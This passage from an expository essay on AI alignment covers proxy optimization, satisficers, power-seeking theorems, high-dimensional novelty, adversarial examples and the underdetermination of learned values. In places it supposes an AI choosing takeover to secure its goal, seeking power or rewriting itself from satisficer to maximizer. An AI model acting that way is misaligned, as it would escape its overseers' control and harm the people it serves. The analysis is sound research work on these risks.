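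A goal's time horizon may matter more than its precision. Suppose the cauldron has a 0.1% chance of losing its water on any given day. If the goal is only that the cauldron be full today, the ordinary plan succeeds 99.9% of the time, and a takeover would have to be more reliable than that to be worth choosing. If the goal is that the cauldron stay full every day for ten years, the ordinary plan succeeds only 2.6% of the time, and a takeover with a 10% chance of success becomes attractive. The score on Mallen's current task is a short-horizon goal. However, a short horizon limits only what the machine has reason to do, and any helpers it builds could continue after the goal has lapsed.

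### Which adequate plan gets chosen

Another remedy keeps the utility function but changes the rule for choosing a plan. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If the threshold for the pink car is 0.95, a plan with a 99.9% chance of success passes, and the machine does not have to improve on it.

A plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes, however extreme it is, so *Mild optimization* concludes that satisficing permits modest plans but doesn't exclude immodest ones. Something other than the threshold has to choose between them, and Yudkowsky argues that extremes can enter at that point. A single maximizing stage anywhere in the system is enough to introduce them. In Arbital's example, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.999 gets its plans from an algorithm that tries to minimize its own use of disk space. If "fill the room with water" takes less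 space to write down than "add four buckets and shut down safely", the algorithm proposes the flood and the satisficer accepts it.

The argument shows that an extreme result is possible, but how likely it is depends on the stage. A search that tries familiar plans first and stops at the first adequate one will usually return a familiar plan. The order of the search then protects people, and they may lose that protection if a more capable system generates its plans in a different order.

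Picking at random among the adequate plans doesn't favour ordinary ones either. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use a version of Pac-Man that can end in death, a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and a maximizer survives in four of them. A satisficer that accepts any ending worth at least 5, and picks at random between the two that qualify, also survives two thirds of the time when averaged over the six assignments. Turner and Tadepalli prove that many decision rules, including random choice, favour the larger set of outcomes under most settings, and they argue that staying alive and keeping options open leads to larger sets. These results are counts over possible goals, so they don't predict what a system with a particular goal will do.

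A satisficer might also turn itself into a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this is an easy way for a system able to rewrite itself to reach its threshold, since a maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility. Readers objected that a satisficer with an adequate plan has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer, and Armstrong replied that it has no reason to avoid it either.

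One reader gave an example in which a satisficer needs to become a maximizer to meet its threshold. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can refuse and take 10 instead. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. Becoming a maximizer would raise it to 9, because she would hold out for the 10. Another reader pointed out that she could choose her whole strategy in advance without rewriting herself.

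The threshold has to be low enough for ordinary plans to pass. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), which studies choices between options with unknown average rewards, defines the optimal threshold as the midpoint between the best average and the second best, so only the best option passes. If the machine could choose only between the ordinary plan for the cauldron, at 99.9%, and the one with copies, at 99.99%, this threshold would be 99.945%, and the satisficer would build the copies.

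Designers can also require a plan to meet several thresholds at once, so that exceeding one does not make up for missing another. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this "satisficing". In the first version of the factory, requiring 25 tonnes, at least 8 hours of rest and no more than 20 degrees keeps the plan close to the usual one because it constrains rest and heat directly. Variables that nobody thought to list remain unconstrained.

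*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that only have to bring the expected value of a total into a target range. For a widget maker, this removes the variance term from Armstrong's formula, and with it the reward for certainty. It also makes a coin toss between 0 and 30 widgets as acceptable as a steady 15. The agents therefore use further criteria, including safety, to choose among the plans that meet the target. In *unoptimised vs antioptimised*, Armstrong draws the same lesson about safe satisficers in general, that designers have to add a precise pressure toward the kind of plan they want as well as remove the pressure to optimize. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better plans in a distribution of ordinary ones, are one attempt to do this.

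## When an extreme setting makes things worse and when it does not

Pushing an omitted variable to its limit harms people only if they care about that variable, and sometimes not even then. Nobody is harmed if the factory's walls end up black, for example. Some extremes are welcome. A factory that maximizes output has a reason to cut scrap to zero, because scrapped material could have become product.

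Optimizing a proxy can cause a shortfall, where people end up with less of what they value than they could have had, or a decline, where they end up with less than they had before. *The reverse Goodhart problem* treats these as separate claims. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The claim that there will be a shortfall is close to a tautology, since the surest way to get the most of what people value is to maximize exactly that. A decline doesn't follow from the definition of a proxy, and it doesn't happen with every proxy.

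### A recommender that improves before it declines

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender example, an extreme setting may or may not make things worse. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing the proxy leaves only revenue and engagement, with no diversity or well-being. People value the sum of all four attributes, so that state is worth about 14.1 to them. That is 5.9 less than the best state for people, which has 5 of each attribute and a total of 20.

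Whether the extreme setting also leaves people worse off depends on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a site that begins with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being are high. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 and the other two at 5, for a total of 16. The squares add up to only 68 of the 100 that the constraint allows, so the recommender can raise revenue and engagement to 5 without lowering the other two, which brings the total to 20. After that, raising the proxy further requires lowering diversity and well-being, and the total eventually falls to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the same pattern of a rise, a plateau and a fall, and when they tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, people always ended up worse off than at the start. But if revenue and engagement had started at 1, the initial total would have been 12,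 and the same final state would have been an improvement.

People can care about an omitted attribute and still be no worse off overall when it falls to zero. If the plain sum of the four attributes were limited to 20, instead of the sum of their squares to 100, optimizing the proxy would still drive diversity and well-being to zero. But revenue and engagement would reach 10 each, for a total of 20, which is the maximum. The original version causes a loss because each added unit of an attribute uses up more of the limit than the one before. Raising revenue from 6 to 7 uses 13 of the 100, while the first unit of diversity uses only 1, so the recommender gives up more diversity and well-being than it gains in revenue and engagement.

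Diminishing returns have the same effect as rising costs. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that people fear proxies because they know their values have certain features, such as diminishing returns. Without such features, an extreme can be the right choice. For example, suppose a player has ten pulls on a machine with two levers and never sees the results. Only one lever pays out, and there is a 60% chance that it is the left one. Ten pulls on the left give 6 expected payouts and an even split gives only 5, so the player should ignore the right lever. But if the value of the payouts grows only with their square root, ten pulls on the left have an expected value of 1.90, less than the 2.28 from seven on the left and three on the right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, likewise warns against assuming that every proxy becomes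 harmful or that stronger optimization always hurts.

### The condition for unlimited loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 identifies when a decline is certain and has no floor. Let *U* be the true utility, which is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute, and let *C* be the cost, as before. They call optimization *u*-costly if true utility ends up at or below the number *u* as the proxy approaches its highest value. The theorem states that these two conditions are equivalent:

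- For every number *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.
- For every *u*, every continuous proxy that rises strictly with the attributes it mentions, and every unmentioned attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that optimization is *u*-costly whenever the lowest possible value of *k* is below *B*.

A set of this kind is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The theorem defines its set without applying the attributes' lower bounds. The compactness condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or bad, so no attribute can make up for an endless loss of another.

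The proof extends the exchange argument behind Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least *u* to people. If *k* can be lowered from there, the robot can get a higher score by lowering it slightly and raising a mentioned attribute. So the states with the highest proxy scores are all worth less than *u*, and a robot that keeps approaching the maximum must end up in one of them.

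Neth's example of happiness and beauty, in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and utility is *x* + *y*, satisfies the condition. The proxy counts only happiness, *x*. If beauty, *y*, could fall below zero, the proxy would push it all the way down:

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the proxy's best state | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

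Happiness can never pass 4.33, because 2ˣ cannot exceed 20, so almost every further unit of beauty given up is a pure loss. Neth also gives a case where compactness fails. The constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*, so each unit of *x* that the optimizer gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. The proxy and the true utility therefore peak in the same state, wherever the lower bounds are.

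Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, which they present as another instance of the theorem, doesn't quite fit it because the decline has a floor. Even if well-being could go negative, the state that maximizes the proxy would leave it at zero, and the total would still end at 14.1.

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, gives four conditions that together make the proxy's best state worse than not using the system at all: the attributes' minimum values are low enough, the cost and value of raising one attribute don't depend on the levels of the others, each unit of any attribute costs at least some fixed amount, and returns diminish toward zero. Not all four are necessary, since the outcome is still worse in Neth's example, where the cost of a unit of beauty shrinks toward zero as beauty falls. The independence condition is also hard to meet in practice because, for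 example, diverse content is worth little on a site that nobody reads.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper called this independence "an incredibly strong assumption". The same reviewer fairly paraphrased Theorem 2 in a way that makes it sound almost empty: an optimizer that can go arbitrarily far does unlimited damage unless there is some way to go arbitrarily far without doing unlimited damage. The theorem makes an intuition precise, but it can't show that real values and real limits satisfy its assumptions.

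### Neth's objections and two weaker conditions

One of Neth's two objections to using compactness to explain why proxies fail is that the theorem guarantees a decline only if some lower bound is low enough, and it may not be. With beauty bounded at zero, someone who starts with 3 of each goes from a utility of 6 to 4.25, while someone who starts with 2 of each goes from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why utility falls in one and rises in the other.

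The other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If no state is worth less than some number *u*, then requiring a utility of at least *u* rules nothing out. The set in the theorem becomes the whole region that the cost allows, which extends to minus infinity, so it isn't compact. Yet proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the utility in the same example to between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x* + *y*)). Someone who starts with 3 of each now falls from 0.998 to 0.986. The ranking of states is unchanged, so the same people gain and lose as before, even though compactness no longer holds.

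The theorem is still correct despite this second objection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to characterize unlimited losses, which a utility function with a floor can't produce. But limited losses can also be a reason to avoid a proxy. Neth therefore proposes two conditions for more modest conclusions. Each is used together with Theorem 1, the result that the proxy drives every unmentioned attribute to its minimum.

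*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that is best for people, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. The proxy's best state sets all of them to their minimums, so it can't be best for people, and there is a shortfall. Neth defends the condition by picturing the attributes as parties bargaining over fixed resources. A good settlement would not leave every unrepresented party with nothing. Because the condition concerns only the utility function's best states, someone who doubts that value can be measured on a scale could still accept it.

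*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the current state. When it holds, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse. The condition requires only a ranking of states. In the example, no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for someone who starts with 3 of each and fails for someone who starts with 2.

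Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. It might gain from publishing more papers that are somewhat less significant. But if papers without any significance would leave its research worse than it is today, however many there were, Actual Balance holds and the policy will eventually backfire. The condition probably fails in a famine. A relief agency that maximizes calories and ignores taste leaves people better off than they were, even though an objective that included taste would do better still.

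Actual Balance is so close to the conclusion it supports that it is hardly independent evidence for it. It is useful because it replaces a vague worry with the question of whether, in a particular case, people would trade their present situation for the best one available without the neglected attribute. Neth thinks they often would not, because the world is already somewhat balanced and there is usually some reason for the way things are. That seems plausible for attributes such as health or freedom, but much less plausible for most of the thousands of others that an objective leaves out.

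The size of the shortfall also affects whether a proxy is worth using. In the example, the best possible total is 6.64 and the proxy reaches 4.25, a shortfall of about 2.4. If finding out what people value and maximizing it would use up more than 2.4 units of utility, the proxy is the better choice.

### Whether naming every variable would help

Since the damage comes from variables that the objective omits, designers could try to stop the optimizer from changing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current value, and the proxy values the rest as people do, each gain in the proxy is a real gain. A recommender that had to keep diversity and well-being at 5 would stop at the total of 20. But the robot would need to know which attributes to hold constant, and there may be a great many. Another conference reviewer pointed out that a robot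 told to keep a growing tree at its current height would have to keep cutting it.

Alternatively, the objective can include every attribute, which can help a lot even if the weights are wrong. If the recommender's objective gives diversity and well-being half their true weight, its best state has about 6.3 each of revenue and engagement and 3.2 each of the other two. The total is 19.0, compared with 14.1 when the proxy omits diversity and well-being. Even a tiny weight on a variable also prevents pointless waste. The factory that sells in batches of 10 tonnes could take away four hours of rest for no gain if its objective gave rest no weight.

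Cross and colleagues show how badly the approach can still fail. They define "tradeoff proxies" as continuous proxies that include every attribute but may weigh them wrongly. They call a proxy *η*-catastrophic if the expected value to people ends up at or below *η* as optimizing power grows without limit, whatever kind of optimizer is used. The frontier consists of the states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. According to their Theorem 6.1, if the feasible set is bounded, an *η*-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier is worth *η* or less to people.

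For the restaurant agent, cheaper ingredients mean more meals but less satisfaction. Suppose satisfaction *a* and meals *b* are limited by *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100, with neither below zero, and people value 2*a* + *b*.

| Proxy | Satisfaction | Meals | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*a* + *b*, the true utility | 8.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| *a* + 2*b* | 4.5 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| *b* + *a*²/30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

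The last proxy rises with satisfaction at every level, but it leads to the same outcome as a proxy that ignores satisfaction, because the first units of satisfaction add so little to the score. Raising satisfaction from 0 to 1 adds 0.033 to the score but reduces the number of meals by 0.050. No tradeoff proxy leads to a value below 10, the lowest on the frontier, so the agent will never serve few meals to unhappy customers.

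The state that scores highest on the proxy can be the worst one for people only if the feasible set has an odd shape. The set must contain a state such that every other feasible state has more of at least one attribute and less of at least one other. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus with such a point. If its corners are (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4), people value *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is 2*x* + *y*, then (10, 0) is the best state by the proxy and the worst for people. They consider such shapes possible but "not terribly natural". They think the same of shapes that rule out partial catastrophes, such as a box in which every attribute can reach its maximum at once.

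Estimating how likely a bad tradeoff proxy is requires a probability for each proxy that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest giving simple proxies higher probabilities, since learned functions tend to be simple, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. The proxy *a* + 2*b* looks simpler than *b* + *a*²/30 and does far less damage, which is mildly encouraging. But simple proxies aren't always safe, because with a straight limit instead of a curved one, *a* + 2*b* would eliminate satisfaction too.

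Even a complete list of variables is therefore not enough unless the exchange rates between them are roughly correct over the whole range that the optimizer can reach. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures, in bits, how much information a proxy carries about what people want. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits. But for any number of bits, there is a proxy that an agent can maximize and improve on the present if its capabilities are limited enough, provided that some of the policies an uninformed agent might choose are better than others.

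The recommender that climbs from 16 to 20 before it declines is a small example of such a benefit. To keep it, the designers would have to stop the optimizer near the peak, while revenue and engagement, the two attributes they measure, were both still rising.

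## Why the best plans are new in many respects at once

A factory that gives up rest for output ends up with a setting anyone can recognize as unusual. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that a strong optimizer changes many variables at once and so arrives at a novel plan. Because the world has many variables, some of that novelty would appear without any optimization, so the premise depends on what optimization adds.

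### Three kinds of novelty

Suppose the factory's records cover only days on which rest rose in step with heat, from 6 hours at 15 degrees to 10 hours at 25. A plan with no rest at 40 degrees puts both variables outside their past range. A plan with 6 hours of rest at 25 degrees keeps both within their past range, but the combination is new because the two values never occurred on the same day.

A plan can also fall outside the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the past points. The factory's hull is the line segment between its coldest and hottest days. A plan is outside the hull if any variable is outside its past range, but a new combination can be inside or outside. Six hours at 25 degrees is outside. If the records held only the coldest and hottest days, 8 hours at 20 degrees would be a new combination inside the hull.

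New combinations are a familiar problem for experimenters who vary one thing at a time, because their data show the effect of changing each variable alone but include no cases where two change together. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) develops a method for predicting such cases that relies on an assumption about how noise enters the data.

Leaving the hull is worse in some directions than in others. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) considers data that all lie on one line or plane. He distinguishes points further along that line or plane from points off it, and calls estimating a function at the second kind "hyperpolation". If the noise level in the hall was the same on every recorded day, any plan that changes the noise is off the data's plane, and the records contain no information about the effect of noise. A guess is still possible when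 a simple pattern explains the data as a slice of something larger, as when a curved patch of lamplight on a wall suggests a cone of light, but infinitely many other patterns fit the same slice.

### How much novelty comes from dimension alone

Suppose the world has 100 independent variables, and each stays in its usual range 95% of the time. The probability that all of them are in their usual ranges at once is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, five are outside. With 10 variables the probability would be 60%, and with 1,000 it would be less than 1 in 10²².

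The full range of past values is wider than the usual range, but with enough variables, a new day will almost certainly fall outside it in at least one of them. If the records cover 1,000 days, a new day has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a record high or low in any given variable. The chance that it sets no record at all is 82% with 100 independent variables and about 2 in a billion with 10,000.

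The convex hull stops containing new points sooner. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of *N* earlier points if *N* is above 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and almost certainly outside if *N* is below it. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

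A high-dimensional ball has almost all its volume near the surface. In 100 dimensions, the part within 95% of the radius contains 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.6%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes from this that data with many real degrees of freedom require extrapolation even when the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in standard image collections, where the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially with the number of pixels considered. The share also fell quickly when they used features computed by a trained network instead of pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million training photographs, 90% of test images were inside the hull when they used 10 of the network's 512 features, 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. The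 problem remains even if the data follow a single winding curve, because the hull has as many dimensions as the smallest flat space containing the curve.

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" concluded that neural networks in use were nearly always extrapolating, meaning that their inputs fell outside the convex hull of the training data. Since those networks worked well, being outside the hull couldn't be a good sign of error. Almost every new photograph of a cat is novel by this measure, so it is hard to infer danger from this kind of novelty.

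Other researchers doubted that hull membership was a useful measure. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had already called the hull "ultimately useless" once the dimensions outnumber the data points. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied directly to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He compressed the 128 features in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers and found that 4 to 8 numbers were enough to preserve their accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images were inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half were inside, so he could compare how well hull membership and distance to the nearest training example predicted mistakes. Distance predicted them better. The classifiers were usually reliable on images just outside the hull but close to a training example, and unreliable on images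 inside the hull but far from every example.

It is less settled how far outside the hull ordinary data fall. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) considers the objection that the distance is negligible, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes it as "significant yet limited", even with only 64 features. Some people who optimize over a learned function confine the search to the hull of the data, but *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) says this may be too strict in high dimensions and discusses an enlarged hull instead.

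*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that extrapolation can be reliable for functions that become smoother in their later variables. The guarantees depend only on the region the new points come from, not on how often each point arises, so they should also cover points that an optimizer picks from that region. They don't help if the function is rough in a variable that the optimizer moves a long way.

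Having many variables is enough to make even an ordinary day new, yet people judge ordinary days without much trouble. The argument therefore holds only if an optimized plan is new in some way that ordinary days are not.

### What optimization adds depends on what change costs

In a simple example, a plan has 100 independent variables with bell-shaped distributions, each measured in standard deviations from its average. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a variable from its average, and about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the average. The plan's score is the sum of the variables, with one weighted 1% more than the others. A variable that the objective omits can also have a weight in this sum, equal to how much a small increase in it helps achieve the objective. The best plan depends on the limit that the optimizer faces.

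| Limit on change | Best plan | Score, in standard deviations of an ordinary day's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable can move by at most 3 | All 100 move by 3 | 30 |
| The squares of the moves add up to at most 100 | All 100 move by about 1 | 10 |
| The sizes of the moves add up to at most 100 | One moves by 100 | 10 |

When each variable has its own limit, optimizing a linear objective pushes every variable to its limit, as in the factory's corner solution. Even a variable with a millionth of the others' weight moves the full distance, because moving it doesn't limit how far the others can move.

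The limit on squares, called a Euclidean budget, restricts the plan's straight-line distance from the average. The first small move in any variable uses very little of the budget and each further move uses more, so the optimizer spreads its changes, moving each variable in proportion to its weight. Suppose it moves 100 equally weighted variables by one standard deviation each. No single variable would attract attention, since each is at least that far out in the favoured direction on 16% of ordinary days. But the ups and downs of independent variables mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 10. The plan's sum of 100 is therefore ten standard deviations out, and chance would produce such a sum on about 8 days in 10²⁴. With *n* variables instead of 100, the same plan is √*n* standard deviations out.

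The squares on an ordinary day also add up to about 100, so the plan is no further from the average than an ordinary day is, and only its direction is unusual. A monitor that checked each variable separately would pass it, as would one that checked the total distance. A check against the convex hull of past days would catch it, because no weighted average of past days can have a higher sum than the highest past day. Over a million days, that highest sum would be about five standard deviations above average, half of what the plan reaches.

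If the cost is proportional to the total change, the optimizer spends the whole budget on the variable with the best return, even though its advantage is only 1%. That variable moves 100 standard deviations while the other 99 stay where they were. Dantzig's litres of vinegar were a result of this kind. The plan is extremely novel, but in only one respect, so it doesn't fit the wording of premise 2. It is also easier to catch, because someone who looks at the plan will notice the extreme value.

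But a single variable rarely has that much room. If no variable can move by more than 3, the same budget moves 33 of them to their limits and a 34th by 1. Real costs usually include both fixed prices per unit and prices that rise with each step, as they do for overtime or very pure materials. Either a limit or a rising cost is enough to make the optimizer turn to the next variable. Nearly everything physical has one or the other, so a large budget will probably change many variables in most cases.

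Weak optimization adds much less. Copying the best of 1,000 ordinary days gives a sum about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, with each variable shifted by a third of a standard deviation on average. Reaching ten standard deviations this way would require searching more than 10²³ days, but an optimizer that can set the variables directly can do it in one step.

### Many small changes to an image

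Image classifiers provided an early demonstration that small changes can add up. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that requires only a linear model.

A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most a tiny amount ε, they can raise the output most by changing every pixel by exactly ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. With *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*, the output changes by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled one network with changes of 0.007 per input value, which is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store on the scale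 they used. For an image with 150,528 input values, changes of this size add up to about 1,054*m* in a linear model. If the weights are all of similar size, random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the output by about 2.7*m*.

This attack has a separate limit for each pixel, so it pushes every pixel to its limit. But because the limits are so tight, the result resembles the plan under a Euclidean budget, in that each variable looks ordinary but the sum is far from ordinary.

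On handwritten digits, whose pixels range from 0 to 1, the attack used a larger ε of 0.25. A linear model that distinguishes 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on the altered ones. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that deep networks also behave in a largely linear way.

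That explanation has not held up well. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that a larger image also has a larger ordinary signal, so the ratio of the attack to the signal stays the same. They enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, and a linear classifier was no easier to fool. They also constructed two classes of images that a linear classifier separates without having any adversarial examples. They argued instead that the boundary between two classes can tilt along directions in which the training data hardly vary, because this barely affects accuracy on the data. An attacker then needs only a short step in such a direction to cross the boundary. This resembles the factory whose noise level never changed, and it may support the larger argument better than linearity did.

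Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity on networks made of many linear pieces. They computed exactly which pieces lie on the straight line between an image and its adversarial copy. The image and its copy were on different pieces, with many others in between. The slope at the original image, which the attack relies on, differed from the slopes along the line by more than 250% on average. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) add that the linear account doesn't easily explain why attacks that recompute the slope after each step work better than a single step. They report that researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist.

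The number of dimensions does seem to matter. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, each at four resolutions. Attacks generally succeeded with smaller changes at higher resolutions. For one undefended seed classifier, the average squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Tanay and Griffin had seen no such effect, perhaps because they enlarged small images, which mostly repeats existing pixels, whereas Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank detailed ones. The two groups also attacked different kinds of model. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design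 of the networks, partly because real image classes violate the assumptions of theories that derive it from geometry alone.

### Correlated variables, costly changes and modest plans

The 0.6% figure assumes the variables are independent, but real variables move together. If the 100 variables formed ten groups of ten, each moving in perfect step, the chance that all stay in their usual range would be 60%, the same as for ten independent variables. Correlation can also make the plan under a Euclidean budget unremarkable. If every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.3, the sum has a standard deviation of about 55 instead of 10. Raising every variable by 1 then puts the sum only 1.8 standard deviations above its mean, a level it reaches on about one day a month.

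But the same correlation makes a plan stranger if the score rewards raising 50 of the variables and lowering the other 50. Such a plan works against the variables' tendency to move together, so its score is about 12 standard deviations from the mean, more than if the variables were independent. A lower effective dimension therefore protects people only if the objective happens to favour directions in which the world already varies, or if the optimizer can't break the correlations. Some correlations reflect physical links that no plan can undo, but others exist only because of how people usually do things. In the factory, rest rose with heat because managers allowed longer breaks on hot days, and an optimizer that sets the schedule can stop allowing them.

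Salvatore and colleagues give an example of an optimizer whose results vary in far more dimensions than the natural data. Natural images of one class in a standard collection vary in only about 10 to 20 effective dimensions, out of 3,072. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 dimensions and looked like noise to people. Much of that variety must come from the random starting points, so the number doesn't measure what the search itself added. The result does show that the network classifies a vast range of inputs unlike its training data with high confidence, and that a search can easily reach them. For networks trained to resist such attacks, the range was narrower, but the images still varied in about 250 effective dimensions for the most resistant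 network. However, an attacker can set every pixel freely, and hardly any optimizer in the physical world has that much control.

Changing the world also takes effort, and some of that effort is needed however small the change. Suppose that moving a variable with weight *w* by *x* adds *wx* to the score and subtracts *x*²/2, plus a fixed penalty for moving the variable at all. Without the fixed penalty, the best move is *x* = *w*, for a gain of *w*²/2. A penalty of 0.02 therefore leaves every variable with a weight below 0.2 unchanged, and a penalty of 0.5 does the same for weights below 1. Such penalties are a good reason to expect most of the world's variables to stay put, but less so as a system becomes more capable, because the penalty for each change is likely to fall.

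Many useful plans also change very little. A program that picks the cheapest supplier for a bolt affects one order, and a navigation system chooses among roads that people already use. Premise 2 is false of such systems because their feasible sets contain few strange plans or none. However, a plan can be novel without disturbing much. Arbital notes of the tendency toward extremes in general that an object can be a freakish instance of what someone asked for without having a large effect on the world. The tiny screwdrivers are an example, since each uses less steel than a normal one.

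The premise holds despite these objections only if the optimizer has many separate levers, most of which affect its score enough to be worth using. It must also be able to break correlations in the training data by moving those levers in combinations that the data never contained. Finally, each lever must become impossible or hard to move further before the budget runs out, since otherwise the plan will be new in only one respect. A search through ordinary plans, or through a short list of options that people wrote, doesn't meet these conditions. A system that designs objects or runs an organization might meet them all, and would come closer with each new thing it learned to control.

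## Why value hypotheses that fit the same data disagree about the best plans

A new plan is hard to judge when the training data fit several accounts of what people want and those accounts rate the plan differently. According to premises 3 and 4 taken together, this tends to happen with the plans an optimizer ranks highest. A plan can be new in many respects and still be easy to judge, as are most photographs outside the convex hull of a classifier's training data.

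### Features that never vary in the training data

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates this with a well-known machine learning parable. Researchers photograph empty woods one day and woods with hidden tanks the next. They train a classifier on some of the pictures, and it sorts the rest very accurately but does badly on new ones. The first day was sunny and the second was cloudy, so the classifier had learned to recognize brightness.

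The tank story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some, the classifier looks for tanks among trees, and in others it tells American tanks from Russian ones. Depending on the version, it actually learns the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The story likely began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

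The parable still illustrates the problem. "Contains a tank" and "is a dim picture" fit every photograph equally well, and brightness is the simpler pattern to learn. Testing the classifier on photographs held back from training doesn't reveal the mistake, because they come from the same two days. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly warns that models of human preferences can be accurate on held-out data and still fail systematically on one group of prompts.

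Soares also describes a real case, which Bird and Layzell published in 2002. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. In a simulation with every feature people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a circuit that oscillates by itself. On real hardware, it produced a circuit that used the tracks of its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation without other machines, "the output oscillates" and "the circuit generates an oscillation" are true of the same circuits.

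In an example from Armstrong, an AI learns to drive people to the airport by watching human drivers, and no passenger dies on any of the drives it watches. "Get there fast" and "get there fast with everyone alive" fit those drives equally well, and would fit a thousand more like them. If the AI then searches for the fastest possible trip, it may find one that no passenger would survive.

Careful driving provides some evidence that speed isn't all that matters, because a driver who brakes before a bend gives up time for something else. But the driver might be protecting the passengers, the car or a clean licence, and the braking alone doesn't show which. The AI might also mistake a side effect for a goal. Every successful drive adds carbon dioxide to the air, so the AI might conclude that drivers want more of it. Armstrong suggests adding examples of bad drives, which also emit carbon dioxide,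 so the AI would no longer have that reason to treat it as a goal. But unless a passenger dies, or nearly dies, in one of the bad drives, they don't show that survival matters.

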